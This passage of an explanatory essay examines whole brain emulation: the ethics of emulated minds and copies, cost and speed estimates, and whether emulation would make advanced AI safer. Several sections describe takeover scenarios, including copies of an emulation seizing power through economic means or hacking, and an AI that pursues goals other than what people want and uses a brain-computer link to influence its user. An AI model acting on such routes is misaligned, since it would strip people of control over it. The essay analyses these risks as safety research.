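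Defenders reply that thinking is unlike rain, because what matters about a brain is how it processes information. Carboncopies' *Your Questions are Welcome!* argues that equations can describe the signals behind behaviour and experience, and that a computer model can carry out those equations. Another common reply is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace Jane's neurons one by one with devices that send identical signals. She would still behave normally and say she felt fine. If biology were essential to experience, hers would fade or vanish without her noticing, which many people find hard to believe.

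The replacement argument makes the biological view seem strange but doesn't refute it. It also assumes that a device could reproduce all of a neuron's effects on its neighbours without using the same chemistry, which no experiment has yet shown for a whole brain.

### Suffering, consent and copies

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Oxford roadmap, thinks people should act before they can settle this. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. The rule, as quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as objectionable as pinching a real mouse's. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests using virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model.

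The rule would apply early, since the foundation expects the first uploads to be small animals, followed by human volunteers in controlled trials. It would also limit research, because an emulated mouse without pain systems would be less accurate and useless for testing painkillers.

The first human emulations might be worse off than the animals. Sandberg warns that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged people whom researchers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he is unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them while researchers tried to make a better version. The procedure would probably destroy the original brain, and he compares undergoing it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

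Jane consented to that risk, but her consent covers the emulation only if the emulation is Jane. A new person would not have been asked. Chomanski holds that the emulation has not consented, at least to the dependence that comes with being software, because nobody can agree to that before existing. An emulation may have an adult's abilities but rely on others for survival as a small child does. Sandberg notes that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter it, or copy it without its knowledge.

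Chomanski uses a thought experiment to test whether this makes creating an emulation wrong. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but the man who accepts will be able to alter the child's mind, or kill the child, by pressing a button. Accepting would be harmless in a world of perfectly just people and clearly wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that in the real world the answer depends on institutions, and prefers competing institutions to a single central authority. But competition would protect Jane's emulation only if it could leave a bad host, and Linssen and Koene warn that emulations built for one company's hardware might be unable to move. They suggest that emulated people could own the computers they run on, and that law could set minimum standards for fidelity, backups and protection from viruses. They fear that without such rules,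 people who could afford only a cheap emulation might live with mental impairments.

Copying a person would also raise legal questions. If both Janes survive, Sandberg asks whether a contract binds both, whether both are guilty of an earlier crime, and how to stop someone from winning an election by copying voters. Ulrich suggests dividing property equally at the moment of branching, so each new copy would reduce everyone's share, but he leaves open which Jane is married to her husband.

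Death would also come in degrees. An emulation destroyed and restored from last week's backup would lose a week, which Sandberg thinks does not seem as bad as ordinary death. He is less sure whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful, fatal experiment knowing that a backup will replace it. If branching identity is right, the version that suffers is by then a separate person from any copy running elsewhere, and restoring the backup does not undo its suffering.

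On 30 June 2024, Sandberg moderated the foundation's online panel on neuroethics, according to Carboncopies' *Livestream Event* (2024). The foundation has since adopted its *Ethics Framework*, an outline of principles covering identity, moral status, fair access and oversight. The framework says that questions such as whether an emulation has moral status must be answered before the technology matures.

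Sandberg doubts that reasoning alone can provide them. He told Live Science that researchers may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would be hard to interpret, because Jane would have said she was conscious. An accurate emulation of her would say so too, whether or not it felt anything.

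## Would brain emulation make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

In the talk that Sulzen introduced, Koene gave survival as one reason to pursue emulation, since people who keep their biological brains may fall behind machines. He said the brain is not optimized for access or modification and concluded, according to the Carboncopies transcript, that adapting "may very well be a survival requirement".

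This conclusion assumes that an emulated person could improve as fast as the machines do and that survival depends on keeping up with them. He defended neither assumption. People already live among machines that outperform them at many tasks, and their prospects beside a far more capable AI would depend largely on that AI's goals.

Carboncopies held a workshop on the subject on 16 March 2019. Koene interviewed Sandberg; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organizations that study threats to human survival; and Ben Goertzel, chief scientist at Hanson Robotics. The event page, Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety*, listed four questions: how a fast link between a brain and an AI would affect safety, whether an emulation could rapidly improve itself, whether emulation research might hasten dangerous AI, and whether merging people with machines would help. Wiley (2019)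 summarized the speakers' answers in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Sulzen had announced the workshop on the podcast, but neither Wiley nor the event page mentions him.

### Keeping up with machines

Tallinn doubted that emulation could keep people competitive with AI. According to Wiley's summary, he said that little could have helped horses compete with cars.

The comparison is a little unfair to Koene, because engineers could alter an emulation, whereas nobody could redesign a horse. But a horse altered enough to match a car would have little of the horse left, and Tallinn had a similar worry about emulations. He imagined very capable ones that were not quite human, because part of a person's humanity had been traded for some other advantage. If such trades are worthwhile, competition will favour the emulations that make them, and what survives under Koene's argument would no longer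 be very human.

Emulations would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), published under the name djbinder, estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors to run at human speed. Memory is the main constraint, because the state of every synapse must stay loaded. That takes three to five petabytes (3 to 5 million gigabytes), and each processor holds 80 gigabytes. Three petabytes would fill 37,500 processors, so the central estimate seems to assume some compression. At $2 per processor per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same processors could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

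An emulation also could not run much faster than a person. The program has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and the calculations for the neurons take about 11. At ten times human speed, they have 10 microseconds, too little for those calculations alone. djbinder wrote the analysis with an AI model and calls many of its figures rough, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for an emulated worker to compete with AI on price.

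### Links and mergers

A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals between a brain and a computer without replacing any part of the brain. Neuralink and other companies hope that a fast BCI will make AI safer. Carboncopies asked what should count as fast, since a link might carry more information than speech and still reach only a tiny share of the brain's neurons. Koene also asked whether anyone could predict what the connection would do to the brain or the computer. Wiley records no answer from the guests.

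According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Tamuz Hod suggested at the workshop, held in Oxfordshire in May 2023, that BCIs could increase the amount of human feedback available to AI systems. Another group wanted to try many uses of BCIs for AI safety in parallel, at less than $1 million per experiment, and then focus on the promising ones. Its members acknowledged that most of these approaches were untested.

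More bandwidth would help if the problem is that people cannot convey what they want quickly enough. It would do little about an AI that understands what people want but pursues something else, and it might give such an AI a faster way to influence the person connected to it.

A merger would go further and integrate an emulated mind with an AI. Carboncopies noted that people propose this to avoid a race between humanity and AI, and that the proposed scenarios need clarifying. If the emulation only uses the AI as a tool, it is in much the same position as a person at a keyboard. If AI components take over parts of its thinking, it may become one of Tallinn's capable but not quite human minds.

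The philosopher Susan Schneider states her objection in the title of an excerpt from her book, *Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*. One reader replied that dying and having an AI simulate their memories and personality would still be the second-best outcome. That preference may be reasonable, but it doesn't suggest that the AI would be safer.

### Could an emulation take off?

A take-off is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of an AI or an emulated mind. Carboncopies complained that people who feared a take-off by an emulation had not explained how it would happen. In his opening talk at the workshop, Koene raised the possibility that a single bad actor could upload and become too powerful for anyone to oppose. Goertzel thought that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that an engineered system should do better.

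Salamon gives a more detailed account in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an undated talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Like Goertzel, Salamon does not think the brain's design suits self-improvement. She compares it to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that it is hard to change one part without disturbing the others.

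But an emulation has other routes to power. Its operator could try small variations and copy the best one onto every available computer, or save an emulated worker when it was most productive and restart it from that point whenever it tired. A group of copies of one person would have fewer coordination problems than an ordinary organization. Salamon suggests that such a group might take over by economic means or by hacking.

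This is a more plausible route for Koene's bad actor than rewriting a brain, since it needs computers but no new theory of intelligence. However, at 20,000 processors each, a thousand copies would occupy about half of the 40 million that djbinder expects the world to have at the end of 2026, and nobody could assemble so many in secret. Simpler brain models might remove this obstacle. djbinder cites an estimate by Carlsmith that a computer could do the same work as the brain with roughly a thousandth of the computation that detailed simulation requires.

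Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open research makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but that openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open methods and open-source software.

Goertzel was more worried in 2019 about the AI already in use, whose main purposes he described as selling, spying and killing. He wanted AI to be controlled democratically rather than by whichever corporate and military leaders held power. Wiley objected that majorities can oppress minorities. Emulation would make the question of who should control AI more urgent, because whoever owned the computers could decide which people to copy.

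### Emulation as a base for safe AI

Despite these risks, Salamon thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. The outcome would therefore depend mainly on whether they designed it more safely.

Salamon's main reason for thinking that brain emulation could make advanced AI safer is lead time. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader of an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of subjective time to design safety measures. Emulations are also more familiar than other AI systems, so society could prepare for them. An operator could put an emulated researcher in a carefully defined role, test the result, restart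 the emulation and test it again. Salamon calls this scenario somewhat dystopian and accepts that moral objections might prevent it.

This benefit depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. At djbinder's limit of about five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 subjective years, and each subjective year would cost about $70 million per researcher. Those 20 years might still be worth buying in an emergency, but they are far fewer than Salamon had in mind.

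Her argument also requires emulations to keep human values. The slow changes by which a brain learns are the hardest part to model, and djbinder points out that they are sensitive to small disturbances. Some antidepressants alter emotional processing, for example, and lost sleep impairs memory. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might respond normally at first and then drift from the original person's character. djbinder fears that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane", and doubts that even a perfect emulation would remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Koene's behavioural tests could catch some of this drift, but a test on the first day would miss changes that take months.

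### Does emulation research speed up dangerous AI?

Salamon was least certain that emulation could come first. Emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these could also speed up AI modelled on the brain.

Sandberg and Koene discussed the same problem in 2019 and concluded that emulation research would not necessarily reveal much of use to AI developers. Wiley explains that emulation depends more on reproducing low-level processes in neurons than on understanding the algorithms of intelligence. This view is close to the main hypothesis of the Oxford roadmap. It would be reassuring if researchers could copy a brain without learning how it works.

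*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong, rejects that reassurance. The post agrees that a complete human emulation would be very valuable and might even protect humanity from dangerous AI, but it argues that the research would do harm before reaching that point. Some parts of the brain are much easier to record and model than others, so researchers will be able to emulate useful pieces long before they can emulate a person, and AI companies are best placed to use those pieces. The post argues that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem does harm, and that most projects that make real progress will stop in that range.

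The post also explains why copying a brain without understanding it may not avoid the danger. A method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which someone else could enlarge and train. Recordings will never cover everything, so researchers will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. Training a component to be useful is easier than making it work like the human one, so each repair could make the emulation more capable but less human. A model without the brain's slow learning processes would reveal less, but the post's author expects it to behave like a person for only seconds or minutes and to be no more useful than existing language models.

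In a reply, a commenter who appears to be the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends brain mapping. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which scientists have already studied in thousands of small experiments. A map of a whole brain would add little to that knowledge, because it captures one moment and does not show how the animal learns. It could add much more about the few thousand groups of neurons behind innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Laboratories now characterize about ten of these groups a year. Knowing how these groups work might help researchers give an AI kinder motives, while being less useful for making one more powerful.

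This is a good argument for some kinds of mapping, but it does not justify projects that aim at a complete emulation, and the commenter agrees with the post about those. The post's author replies that a whole-brain map would include the cortex, and that many AI researchers have already excused work on more powerful systems by promising benefits for safety.

Another commenter calls the danger mostly moot because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The author replies that the safety case for emulation assumes a human mind has some decisive ability that current AI lacks, and that a project close to success would therefore have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could use it. The commenter answers that researchers can already read every activation in a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks, so a scan of every neuron might be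 equally uninformative.

The history of the field gives the post little support so far. Its author has the impression that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved. djbinder estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That estimate is compatible with the post's argument because it covers the likely effect of spending money now, while the post is concerned with a project that nearly succeeds. The risk looks small for now, but it would grow with the progress that Carboncopies hopes for.

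### Which will come first?

In 2023, a Foresight Institute workshop brought thirty researchers together to ask whether emulation could arrive soon enough to make AI safer. The institute set out three conditions for this: advanced AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation considerably, and that effort must not create other serious risks.

The speakers differed widely about timing. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought scanning one would take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple of Oxford presented an uploading plan that assumed advanced AI was ten years away. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. She wanted to keep technical insights from emulation research confidential,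 whereas Eckersley and Sandberg had leaned towards openness. The economist Robin Hanson thought an age of emulations might start in the next century and expected the changeover to take under ten years. Jacob Cannell thought emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AGI.

McIntyre's five years end in 2028. No mouse connectome exists yet, and djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain would now cost about $4 billion, even with an optimized system that nobody has built.

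Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is now one of the most confident advocates. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, spoke at the 2023 workshop, and its advisers include Sandberg and Hanson. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* promises an engineering sprint instead of decades of research. The company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and reports a rate of one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, scanning a whole mouse brain (about 500 cubic millimetres) would take more than 40 years, and a human brain 100,000 years. Eon says the rate is accelerating, but it would have to increase many thousandfold to make a human scan practical.

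AI systems have begun to do a growing share of AI research, while the best emulations are incomplete models of insects. Engineered AI is therefore the more likely source of any take-off, as Goertzel expected. If AI becomes dangerously powerful within the next decade, emulation will probably arrive too late for people who hope to use it to keep pace.

AI might speed up emulation by solving its remaining problems, a possibility that Salamon also raised. djbinder estimates that this would still take at least six months after AGI arrives, and more realistically over a year, because laboratories would have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and scan a human brain. By then, people would already be relying on an AI much more capable than any emulation. They would not need emulations to protect them from that AI if it was safe, and they could hardly trust it to build emulations if it was dangerous.

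A worldwide halt to AI development could change this by giving emulation time to catch up. djbinder estimates about a 1 percent chance that countries agree to such a halt and emulations would be useful for safety. Even then, spending $100 million on emulation today would bring it forward by only about nine days. If emulations took a year to build after AGI and the halt might collapse in any month, those nine days would raise the chance of finishing before it collapsed by less than one percentage point. These probabilities are little more than guesses, and djbinder calls the calculation very stylized. The post's objection would also apply again under a halt, since its author regards emulation research as AGI research and would expect it to undermine the ban.

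Some supporters of emulation no longer expect it to arrive before advanced AI. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* still prefers it to other routes to safety, but gives it less than a 5 percent chance of competing with AI companies in a free market. Another commenter, who is interested in emulation mainly as a way to revive people from preserved brains, expects it to come after major AI transitions, if people survive them.
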